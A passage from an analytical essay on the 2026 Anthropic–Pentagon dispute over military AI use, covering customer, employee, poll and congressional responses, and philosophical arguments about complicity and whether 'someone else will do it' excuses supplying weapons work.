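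Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, fought the deal from inside the company and resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July, Turner describes appealing to Dean and drafting a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. Turner says that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in, that nobody evaluated the framework, and that the company then signed quietly. If Google never proposed such terms, nobody learned what the Pentagon would have accepted. Turner anticipates the objection that the Pentagon might have rejected them anyway.

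Anthropic's refusal prompted the February letter, since the signers wrote it to support the refusal. It is less clear that the refusal started the wider protest, because Turner's account begins with Google's part in immigration enforcement in January, before the dispute became public. The letters and resignations may have contributed to Google's two-month delay, though Google also had a contract to negotiate. There is no public evidence that the protests improved the contract's terms.

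### Customers who switched

Most news stories about the customer reaction relied on data from Sensor Tower, a market research firm. According to the firm's own account, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday 27 February, when OpenAI reached its deal, to Saturday 28 February. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls ran at three times their average for the previous month. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold on the Saturday and doubled again on the Sunday.

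Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday 27 February and another 51% on Saturday, when Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's US downloads first exceeded ChatGPT's on 2 March, while Appfigures estimated that this had happened on the Saturday (Singh, 2026, *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts*).

The dispute very likely caused the uninstalls, given their timing. ChatGPT's downloads were still growing on the Friday and fell as soon as the deal became known. OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract since June 2025, but uninstalls had been normal in the month before. People seem to have objected to OpenAI taking the work just after Anthropic had lost it for holding to its limits.

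Claude's rise is harder to explain, because it began earlier. According to Fortune (2026), Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th in late January and outside the top 20 on 22 February, two days before Hegseth's ultimatum. Most of the climb therefore came before the public break, although the last 20 places probably took far more downloads than the first 100. Anthropic had also just released a feature letting new users import their memories from other chatbots.

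The change in ChatGPT's audience was also smaller than these percentages suggest. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls. ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily American users than the week before, its worldwide daily users rose 3% on the Monday, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

ChatGPT uninstalls were still rising on 3 March, when Sensor Tower's figures end, but the app kept growing. In June it reached a billion monthly users faster than any app before it (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). Its market share fell below 50% for the first time that month, but *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) describes consumers increasingly choosing Gemini. Google had signed its own classified deal by then, so people who moved to Gemini were not avoiding companies that work for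 the Pentagon. Nobody has published figures on how many of the people who left in February stayed away.

Even a brief boycott can affect a company if it comes while the company is making a decision. Within days, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI was working with the Pentagon to clarify it. The amended surveillance clause followed. Altman was answering employees and journalists as well as customers, so it isn't possible to say how much the uninstalls contributed to the change.

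### Anthropic's supporters in court

In March, employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic's lawsuit in an amicus brief, a statement to the court from people who are not parties to the case. They signed as individuals, and Fortune (2026) called it an unusual show of solidarity between rival companies' staff. By Turner's account, Dean was among the signers. The chief executives were much less friendly. Amodei called Altman's public statements "straight up lies", and Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

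A group of 199 founders, engineers and investors asked the Pentagon to withdraw the supply chain risk designation and Congress to examine whether it was legal. Former defense and intelligence officials from both parties also asked Congress to investigate, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group whose vice president of policy was one of those officials.

The employees' brief probably did not change the outcome. Judge Lin could have ruled for Anthropic based on the government's own documents, without hearing from anyone at Google, and Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit. The brief is better evidence of how employees reacted to the punishment. Hegseth may have frightened managers at other companies, but some senior staff at those companies were willing to oppose him under their own names.

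### What the polls asked

Several organizations polled Americans within weeks of the break. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, commissioned a survey of 1,976 adults in which 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even when the government disagrees. Fewer agreed when asked about AI and particular uses such as autonomous weapons.

In a poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) asked whether companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their AI tools, or whether the military should be able to use them any way it wants. In *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Change Research surveyed 1,541 registered voters and included compromise as an answer. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) is by Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes warrantless surveillance.

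| Poll | Question | On the company's side | On the government's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February | May companies restrict their AI from uses like surveillance and autonomous weapons? | 53% | Not given here |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | May companies restrict military use, or may the military use AI any way it wants? | 44% | 25% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | Who decides if a company objects to a military use? | 42% | 17% (23% wanted a compromise) |
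| Change Research, same poll | Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% | 31% |
| Demand Progress, March | May the government compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% said no | Not given here |

More people sided with the company than with the government in every comparison, although in three of the five rows they were not a majority. The wording of the questions probably helped Anthropic a little. Change Research told voters that Anthropic's rules were meant "to prevent misuse" and that Hegseth thought companies had a duty to support national defense "without conditions". YouGov's phrase "any way it wants" is also broader than the Pentagon's actual demand, which covered lawful uses.

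When the question named Anthropic and Hegseth, respondents divided by party. Democrats preferred Anthropic to Hegseth by 78% to 4%, while Republicans preferred Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Independents sided with Anthropic by 60% to 17%. Military families did too, by a narrower 44% to 35%.

These polls show that Anthropic's position was popular enough for a politician to adopt it safely, at least outside the Republican Party. They cannot show that the refusal changed anyone's mind, because the pollsters did not ask the same questions before the dispute.

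In April, YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) asked people about the premise of the inevitability argument, that AI weapons will be built and adversaries will not pause to debate them. The statement was taken almost word for word from Karp's essay, and 60% agreed with it while 12% disagreed. People tend to agree with a confident statement when they are offered no alternative, so the true figure may be lower. Still, many Americans seem to think that AI weapons are coming, and a good number nevertheless want suppliers to be able to refuse.

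### The 2027 defense bill

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* that if the public finds the uses the Pentagon demanded unacceptable, people should pass new legal restrictions. Unlike a single developer's refusal, a new prohibition would narrow every "any lawful use" contract at once, including those with suppliers that never asked for limits.

Congress has come closest to limiting military AI by law in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defense policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, which includes rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main requirements. Personnel would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders and operators would have to be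 able to take ultimate responsibility for the use of force. Human operators would need to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, test systems under realistic conditions, and track failures and near misses. The rules would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Much of the Senate language already exists in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but writing it into law would stop the Pentagon from dropping it. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from that directive, which has never clearly defined it. Anthropic's lawyers objected to similar wording in February. On 5 June, Trump told the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly and to update the directive within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly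 amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, conclude that the Senate language would effectively override this order. That may be too strong, since a weapon could meet the standard without a person approving each strike.

The draft is weaker on surveillance, the subject over which Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon had reportedly collapsed. Its protections for Americans are less specific than those in other bills that Democratic senators had introduced. It also leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

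The Senate Armed Services Committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. It also drafted its own proposal for a robotics command and wanted agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, available throughout the department, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

This combination may be why Republicans could support it. The language mostly follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority put it into the base text, the version the committee worked from, so Democrats didn't have to win a vote to add it. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. Mark Kelly, a Democrat who had written part of the AI language, voted against it because of its cost and the war with Iran.

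Anthropic's refusal probably helped put these subjects on the agenda. Democrats introduced several bills on autonomous weapons and surveillance within a few months. But members of both parties had sought the nuclear provision in 2023, and the directive dates from the same year. Trump's order came three days before Reed and Coons introduced their bill. The war had also drawn attention to AI targeting, especially after a missile killed 175 people at an Iranian school and people speculated that Claude had been involved. These events could have led to a similar text even if Anthropic had signed in February.

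The bill has been stuck since the summer. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to the war and the amount of spending, not to the AI rules. The House passed its own version eight days later, 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version would create a program for reporting AI incidents, which overlaps with the Senate's plan. It would also speed up the approval and deployment of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

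In October the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put robust limits on military AI in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). By early December negotiators were busy with other disputes. Senator Tim Kaine expects the bill to be settled alongside defense spending (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). Government funding runs out after 11 December, and Democrats want to bar offensive operations against Iran as part of a deal, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). The most visible campaign to add AI provisions to the bill is now about exports of Nvidia chips to China.

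The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the current Congress doesn't finish the bill, the AI rules will lapse and Democrats can write a stricter version. They will not have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they would still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes, but they will be able to hold investigations without either. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes that Democrats have promised to closely examine the Pentagon's contracting from Trump's first two years, which could include its treatment of Anthropic.

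Even a law might not reliably bind the Pentagon. War on the Rocks reported in October that the administration had denied Congress's authority to limit its power under last year's defense bill, or had refused to follow parts of it. If the Pentagon ignored a law, Congress would have to cut funding, investigate or impeach an official to enforce it.

### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can point out that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all reached agreements for classified work despite the protests, so the Pentagon got its substitutes. Such contracts can run for years after the public loses interest. Neither Congress nor the Geneva talks have produced a new binding limit on military AI, and ChatGPT kept growing. Even the people who cared most have moved on to other concerns. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter, but they were asking Washington for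 a way to slow down AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

The sceptic is right about the contracts, and they are a strong reason not to expect protest to keep frontier AI from the military. The argument that the refusal changed nothing is less convincing, because OpenAI's surveillance clause became stricter while its users and employees were protesting. That argument also treats the Senate text as worthless because it is unfinished, and it is too early to conclude that.

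The evidence of a response to Anthropic's refusal is strongest for customers. Sensor Tower's daily data show an abrupt change in their behavior when OpenAI signed, and Altman revised the deal within days. Employees also reacted to the refusal, but Google's managers signed despite their objections. Congress could change far more than either group because its rules would apply to every supplier. But those rules are less clearly linked to the refusal, and they may be dropped before the month ends.

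## Whether "someone else will do it" is an excuse

Suppose the sceptic is right and a developer's refusal has no effects. The military gets an equally good model the same day, no other company hesitates, and legislators ignore it. According to the inevitability argument, refusing was therefore pointless. Philosophers have debated for half a century whether that conclusion follows, often using weapons research as their example.

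MacAskill's example of George, the chemist whose weapons job would otherwise go to a more zealous rival, comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George opposes research into chemical and biological weapons, but he has just finished his doctorate, his health is poor and he can't find other work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. The older chemist who offers to get him the post isn't keen on the research either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on without George.

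Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. If George accepts the job, the research goes more slowly and his family is better off than if he refuses. Williams thought a utilitarian would have to say that George should obviously accept.

Counting less direct effects would do little to help a utilitarian avoid this conclusion. George might feel terrible about the job, but if accepting it is the best thing to do, his guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards and can't carry much weight. He is also too obscure to set an example for other chemists, whose minds are probably made up anyway. This argument about setting an example would not work for a famous AI company, because Williams accepted that precedents can matter when the act is public and the person has some standing.

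Williams objected that utilitarians hold George responsible for whatever his rival does after he refuses, as if George had done it himself. They also treat his opposition to these weapons as one preference among many, which the rival's plans can outweigh. Williams found it absurd to ask a man to set aside a conviction he has built his life around whenever other people's projects outweigh it. He argued that this demand separates George from his own actions and is, in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity. He concluded that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case.

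This objection applies better to individuals than to companies. An engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind could say that opposing military AI is part of what their life is about. A company has no life in that sense. Its founders may have convictions, but they also act for employees and investors who may not share them. An appeal to integrity also doesn't show that the commitment is a good one, since George's rival may be as devoted to nerve gas as George is to getting rid of it.

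### What the excuse leaves out

Jonathan Glover looked for an answer that would satisfy people who judge acts by their consequences. His 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation) opens with a weapons scientist much like George, and with people who used the same excuse to defend British arms sales to South Africa. France had indeed become South Africa's main supplier after Britain restricted its sales in 1964. But Glover noted that the excuse would justify almost anything. Someone will always take a job as a hired killer or a police torturer, and few people think this excuses the person who takes it.

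He spent more time on the scientist than on the arms sales. "If I don't do it, someone else will" may be true of the weapons work, but the decision has other effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the person who would otherwise have taken the job might not do. Refusing on principle also makes the work a little less respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion, while accepting makes it a little more so. Applicants who were turned down will only complain about the job market. Someone who has refused can also campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite.

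A scientist might plan to take the job and work as slowly as possible without being fired. Oskar Schindler did something similar in his munitions factories. Glover thought this was harder than it sounds, because a person who has to deceive colleagues every day may not be able to keep the habit out of the rest of their life.

Some of these effects reinforce themselves. Glover called them spirals and compared them to a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales. Refusals can work the same way if each one encourages the next.

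Glover admitted that side effects won't always be enough reason to refuse. For an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects, they may favor taking the job. He also didn't think it would help to ask "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that the question has to include every relevant fact about the act. The scientist should therefore ask what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. The research would go ahead as before, just as it would if only one scientist did so.

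An engineer on a large team may have a different excuse, that one person's share of the work is too small to matter. Glover answered this with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. On the second, each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home believing that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as after the first raid. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

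The story is a good reply to the claim that a small part in a harmful project doesn't count. It isn't a reply to the claim that someone else would do it anyway, because if another bandit were waiting to take the same beans, the villagers would go without lunch either way.

### Harm that several suppliers do together

Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to judge each act only by its own effects. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did. If only the effects of single acts mattered, neither would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

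His rule for deciding whose acts belong to the set is to pick out the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the victim would have escaped harm. It has to be the smallest group because the man would also have lived if both shooters and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire one of his killers.

Suppose three companies each supply a military with a model good enough for some wrongful use, so none of them could prevent the use by withdrawing alone. On Parfit's view, each may still be acting wrongly, because together they make it possible. The view fits George's case less well. Both gunmen fired, but George's rival has done nothing and would take the job only if George refused. It isn't clear that someone who would have acted, but hasn't, can belong to the group. Parfit's view is therefore a better reply to the excuse when a military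 already uses several suppliers at once, as the Pentagon now does.

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), doubted that a group's duty determines what its members should do. The three companies together may have a duty to stop, but no single company is the group. If one of them could do more good by continuing, appealing to the group's duty doesn't settle whether it outweighs the company's own.

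By then Parfit had given up the idea himself. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unfinished draft, he wrote that the two gunmen together acted wrongly but that neither did individually, if "wrong" means failing to do what would have been best given all the facts. Blame depends instead on what each had reason to believe and was trying to do. A gunman who knew nothing of the other was attempting murder. If the two had agreed to shoot, each had made it more likely that the other would. Parfit asked why a gunman who was certain that the other would fire anyway shot at all. One could ask the same of a supplier that is sure of being replaced. It may want the money or believe that the work is good, but the fact that someone else would do the work isn't a reason to do it.

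In the draft, Parfit also gave useful advice to people who aren't certain what others will do. If refusing has no downside and there is even a slight chance that enough others will refuse, Parfit thought they should refuse, since it can't make things worse and might make them better. If refusing alone has a real downside, they have to predict what the others will do and act accordingly. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, American AI developers are clearly in the second position.

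Kagan thought ordinary reasoning about risk could replace the appeal to groups, much as it did in the earlier case of a thousand missing workers. If a butcher orders 25 more factory-farmed chickens whenever 25 have been sold, a shopper who doesn't know which purchase will trigger the order should expect to cause the suffering of one chicken. More generally, if *n* similar acts together do harm *B* and good *g*, and each is equally likely to trigger the harm, the expected value of each act is (*g* − *B*) / *n*, which is negative whenever the acts together do more harm than good.

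This works only if every act is equally likely to be decisive. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports an objection that the philosopher Julia Nefsky takes from Mark Budolfson. Someone who knows how much slack a supply chain has may have good reason to think that one purchase is nowhere near the point where it would matter. A developer may know just as much about its rivals. If two of them already have equally good models on the military's network and have agreed to the disputed use, a third company's refusal has close to zero chance of being decisive.

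Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help without making a difference. She uses Parfit's example of ten thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man about one drop, which he can't feel. Nefsky thinks that adding a pint can still be progress toward relieving the men's thirst. But Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, insists that some contributions are superfluous. A pint poured into a full cart would be superfluous.

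On Nefsky's account, a company has a reason to refuse as long as enough others might also refuse, even if its own refusal won't decide the outcome. It loses that reason once some other supplier with an adequate model is certain to be willing. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that the account fails the tests Nefsky set for a solution.

### Taking part in a wrong

People who refuse to help with something they think is wrong often don't expect to prevent it. They refuse because they don't want to be complicit, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. In *Complicity* (2000), one of the fullest accounts of this idea, Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for a harm when they intentionally do their part in the project that causes it, regardless of how much difference their part makes. One of his examples is the Allied bombing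 of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and Kutz held each of them accountable for what they did together, even though the city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed at home.

In Kutz's view, the right response to a participant depends on what the participant intended and on who is responding. A survivor of the bombing may therefore fairly resent an airman, even if a fellow airman has no standing to criticize him.

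His focus on intention makes some suppliers easier to judge than others. A company that adapts a model to choose targets clearly intends to take part in targeting, but one that sells the same model to millions of customers, including an air force, may not intend to take part in any particular strike.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that Kutz's account can't explain why anyone should join a good project. Someone who thinks a pint of water would be useless won't see pouring it as "doing my part". Kutz could answer that pouring the water expresses solidarity, but holding up a supportive banner would do that just as well. The objection seems weaker when the project is bad, because a person can want no part in a killing without thinking that staying out will save the victim.

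It can also be hard to say who belongs to a group that does harm. If everyone who contributes in any way belongs, the group probably includes the company that sells a military its office chairs. *Participation and Collective Harm* calls the problem of deciding who belongs notoriously tricky and offers a solution.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked in humanitarian aid, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the person contributed, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution matters more if the wrong could not have happened without it, if it came close to the wrong itself, and if nobody can undo it. A supplier that is easy to replace is therefore less complicit, but still not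 innocent.

Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be justified. In 1994, men who had organized the genocide in Rwanda took control of refugee camps in Zaire and diverted aid to rebuild their forces. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that November, while other sections stayed into 1995 because the refugees needed doctors. The sections that stayed helped the killers to some extent, but they saved lives and did not share the killers' aims. In Lepora and Goodin's view, this complicity counted against staying, but stronger reasons could outweigh it.

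This way of grading complicity supports partial refusals. A developer whose model schedules aircraft maintenance contributes only remotely to any killing and would be only slightly complicit, even in an unjust war. If the same model picked out people to attack, the developer would contribute much more directly to the wrong. It could reasonably supply the model for the first use and refuse the second, even if another company would supply both.

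### Rotblat leaves the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, in early 1944. He wrote in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", that he had joined because he was afraid Hitler would get a bomb and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop him from using it. In March 1944, by his account, he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its program, he asked to resign. He left for Britain on Christmas Eve.

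His departure made no visible difference to the bomb. The project tested one in July 1945, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. His leaving couldn't influence his colleagues much either, because security officers suspected him of spying and he had to promise not to tell the other scientists why he was leaving. His refusal therefore had almost none of the side effects Glover relied on, though it freed him for other work, and he later moved into medical physics.

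Kutz's account better explains why leaving might have mattered. Rotblat had joined a project to deter Hitler, and he withdrew when it became one he did not support. He had still helped to build the bomb for most of a year, and leaving could not undo that.

Rotblat wondered why so few others had left. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use it.

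Those who stayed and tried to influence that decision had no more success than he did. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. Truman probably never saw it.

In 1957 Rotblat helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995. His refusal may have given him some of the authority he needed for that work. But Szilard, who had stayed on the Manhattan Project, was active in Pugwash too, so it is hard to credit much of what Pugwash did to Rotblat's refusal.

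### When refusing is the wrong choice

In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person lets lies come into the world, but not with his help. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle and thought that others often suffer so that people who follow it can keep their hands clean. If George refuses and his rival perfects a new nerve agent sooner, its victims gain nothing from George's integrity. This reminded Glover of an old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion, which stands for her one good deed. Other sinners hold on to her, and the onion breaks when she kicks them away and shouts that it is hers.

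Glover also suggested that the principle is so attractive because people admire the courage of someone like Solzhenitsyn and conclude that he must have acted rightly. But someone can admire a person's character and still think that the person chose wrongly.

Williams partly answered the charge of self-indulgence by arguing that George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and isn't just an unpleasant feeling he is trying to avoid. Telling him to ignore the feeling doesn't show that the belief is false. Glover replied that people sometimes examine such feelings, decide they are exaggerated, and overrule them without losing their integrity.

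Williams thought other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In his other example, a traveler named Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to execute twenty innocent villagers. The captain offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one of them, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams thought Jim probably should. If so, a personal refusal can be wrong when it would lead to enough deaths, however deeply the person objects to the act.

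A developer that expects a more reckless rival to take its place if it refuses has a problem like George's, and Altman gave his employees much the same reason for OpenAI's deal. Accepting may do real good if the developer is right about the rival and will be more careful itself. But a company can easily believe both when a large contract is at stake.

Refusing to supply a weapon can also wrong the people it would have protected. In 1991 the United Nations banned arms sales to Yugoslavia, and the ban still covered Bosnia after it became independent. Bosnian Serb forces had inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment, so the ban mostly hurt the Bosnian government, which argued that it was being denied its right to self-defense. Countries that obeyed the embargo kept out of the war, but they arguably helped the stronger side. Rotblat, too, believed he had good reason to work on the atomic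 bomb as long as Hitler might have one.

A developer whose model could save many people in a state defending itself against an unjust attack may have a duty to supply it. An objection to war in general would be a weak excuse for refusing. But the duty would cover only what the defense needs, and it's hard to see how it could require a company to help a government carry out mass surveillance of its own citizens. A long-term contract also covers unforeseen wars, some of which may be unjust, and people disagree about whether a supplier or an elected government should judge whether a war is just.

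The duty to supply the military is also hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else will do it. Parfit imagined that he could save either one person's life or another person's arm, and that someone else would certainly save the life if he didn't. He concluded that he should save the arm, because the first person would live either way. By the same reasoning, a developer with a perfect substitute protects nobody by supplying the military. Its critics can't consistently say, of the same use, that its refusal will achieve nothing and that it will leave soldiers without a tool they need. The duty to supply a just defender is strongest when nobody else can do it, and in that case the claim that someone else will is false.

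### Who needs the fourth step

Even if the fourth step of the inevitability argument is true, moral views differ on whether a developer still has any reason to refuse a wrongful use.

| View | Is there still a reason to refuse if the military loses nothing? |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Only if refusing has other good effects |
| Parfit in 1984 | Yes, if several suppliers together make the use possible |
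| Nefsky | Only while enough others might still refuse |
| Williams | Yes, if supplying would violate a commitment central to someone's life |
| Kutz | Yes, if supplying means intentionally taking part |
| Lepora and Goodin | Yes, but a weaker one, which other reasons may outweigh |

Utilitarians can call a refusal pointless only if the fourth step is true and the refusal has no worthwhile side effects. Williams and Kutz think a refusal could be justified even if the step is true, so better evidence about substitutes would not change their minds. It might change Lepora and Goodin's minds, because they give less weight to a contribution that is easy to replace.

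The views that don't depend on the fourth step depend instead on the use being wrong. Helping a military do what it ought to do isn't complicity. An official who thinks autonomous weapons will save soldiers and civilians doesn't need the excuse that someone else would build them. People use that excuse when they suspect the work is wrong, or when they are talking to someone who does.

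## Who should set limits on military use

Some of Anthropic's critics worry that its refusal might work, because they think elected leaders should set limits on the military and a company that imposes its own takes that decision away from voters. The administration made this argument from the start. Hegseth wrote in a post of 27 February, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced in full, that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael called Anthropic's position undemocratic and said the Pentagon would not let a company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Lawfare.

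The objection that a supplier's conditions set military policy is hard to combine with the argument that governments will get frontier AI anyway. If the Pentagon can get an equally good model without the conditions next week, the conditions don't take a decision away from anyone. They may amount to policy if it can't, but then refusing isn't futile. A critic can consistently make both arguments only about different times. Anthropic's conditions had real force in February, when Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks, and much less by October.

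### Luckey's question about definitions

Palmer Luckey made the best-known version of the argument in a post that Stratechery quotes. He questioned what "civilian", "autonomous" and "defensive" mean. For example, he asked whether a supplier's rule allowing autonomous systems only for defense would cover protecting an asset during an attack, or stationing a carrier group off the coast of a country that considers the United States the aggressor. Someone has to keep answering such questions, and Luckey wants it to be someone voters can remove, because the answers set military policy.

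The problem already arises with Phalanx, a radar-guided cannon that American warships have carried since the 1980s and that can shoot down missiles without human involvement. Sanders and Schneier cite it as an early autonomous weapon. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human in the loop, which seems to include Phalanx, but Anthropic's ban was on "lethal autonomous warfare". That wording might allow Phalanx to fire at a missile but not at a piloted aircraft, though Anthropic probably didn't intend to forbid either.

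But laws need interpreting too. If Congress banned autonomous weapons, officials and judges would have to decide what counted as one. A company that writes a condition into a contract also doesn't have to interpret it. It can define the terms in advance, or let a court or a security-cleared arbitrator settle disputes. The Pentagon did most of the interpreting of Anthropic's contract, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Luckey's argument is stronger against a supplier that wants to rule on cases as they come up, as Anthropic did if Michael is right about the real-time exceptions.

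In an essay quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, former Trump administration adviser Dean Ball wrote that Anthropic's limits felt more like policy than technical constraints. This seems right about the limit on surveillance and mostly wrong about the limit on weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that his proposals came from knowing how the models fail, and were not meant to second-guess its expertise in running operations. That is a fair description of the weapons limit, since a manufacturer may warn that its product isn't reliable enough for a job. It is less convincing for the surveillance limit. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, but its main objection was that the government shouldn't be conducting this surveillance at all. The argument from democracy therefore applies mainly to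 the surveillance limit.

In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), Luckey also warned of a "corporatocracy" if defense companies go beyond what the law requires in choosing whom to work with, and said the government should tell him whom he can and cannot sell to. Companies already have to obey bans on selling weapons to particular countries, but that doesn't mean they must sell to their own government whenever it asks, and a firm doesn't set foreign policy by never bidding for a Pentagon contract.

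### A satellite network and a superweapon

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, sides with Anthropic but thinks the Pentagon had a good reason to turn the company down. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he imagines a future Democratic administration negotiating with Elon Musk for access to Starlink, the satellite network owned by his company SpaceX. Musk reserves the right to cancel if he decides the military is using Starlink in a war Congress hasn't authorized. Patel would reject this condition, though it sounds reasonable, because a military can't give a private company a "kill switch" on technology its operations depend on.

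The comparison with SpaceX fits OpenAI's agreement better than Anthropic's, because SpaceX could switch off a customer and Anthropic had no such control over Claude. In any case, Patel thinks the government should respond to such a condition by buying from someone else. He joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit because the government had gone much further.

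Noah Smith, the economics writer who publishes Noahpinion, is less sympathetic to the company. Like Ben Thompson, he bases his argument on how powerful AI may become. He argues that a state needs a monopoly on force, which is why no country lets a private citizen own a nuclear bomb. Many people in the industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as such a bomb. Smith concludes that no state, democratic or not, can leave it under private control, and he advises developers to submit. He is a friend of Amodei's and dislikes Hegseth's methods, but he thinks neither fact affects the argument.

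Smith's argument is about who possesses the technology, while the 2026 dispute was about contract terms. Like Thompson's, his argument applies just as much to xAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms. Smith also asks why the United States doesn't regulate AI agents as weapons, but he is mostly worried about what members of the public might do with them. For example, an angry teenager might get an agent to design a deadly virus and order a sample from a laboratory. Rules against this would limit who may use a model. They could be wise, but they wouldn't settle whether a model's developer may refuse to let the military use the model for surveillance.

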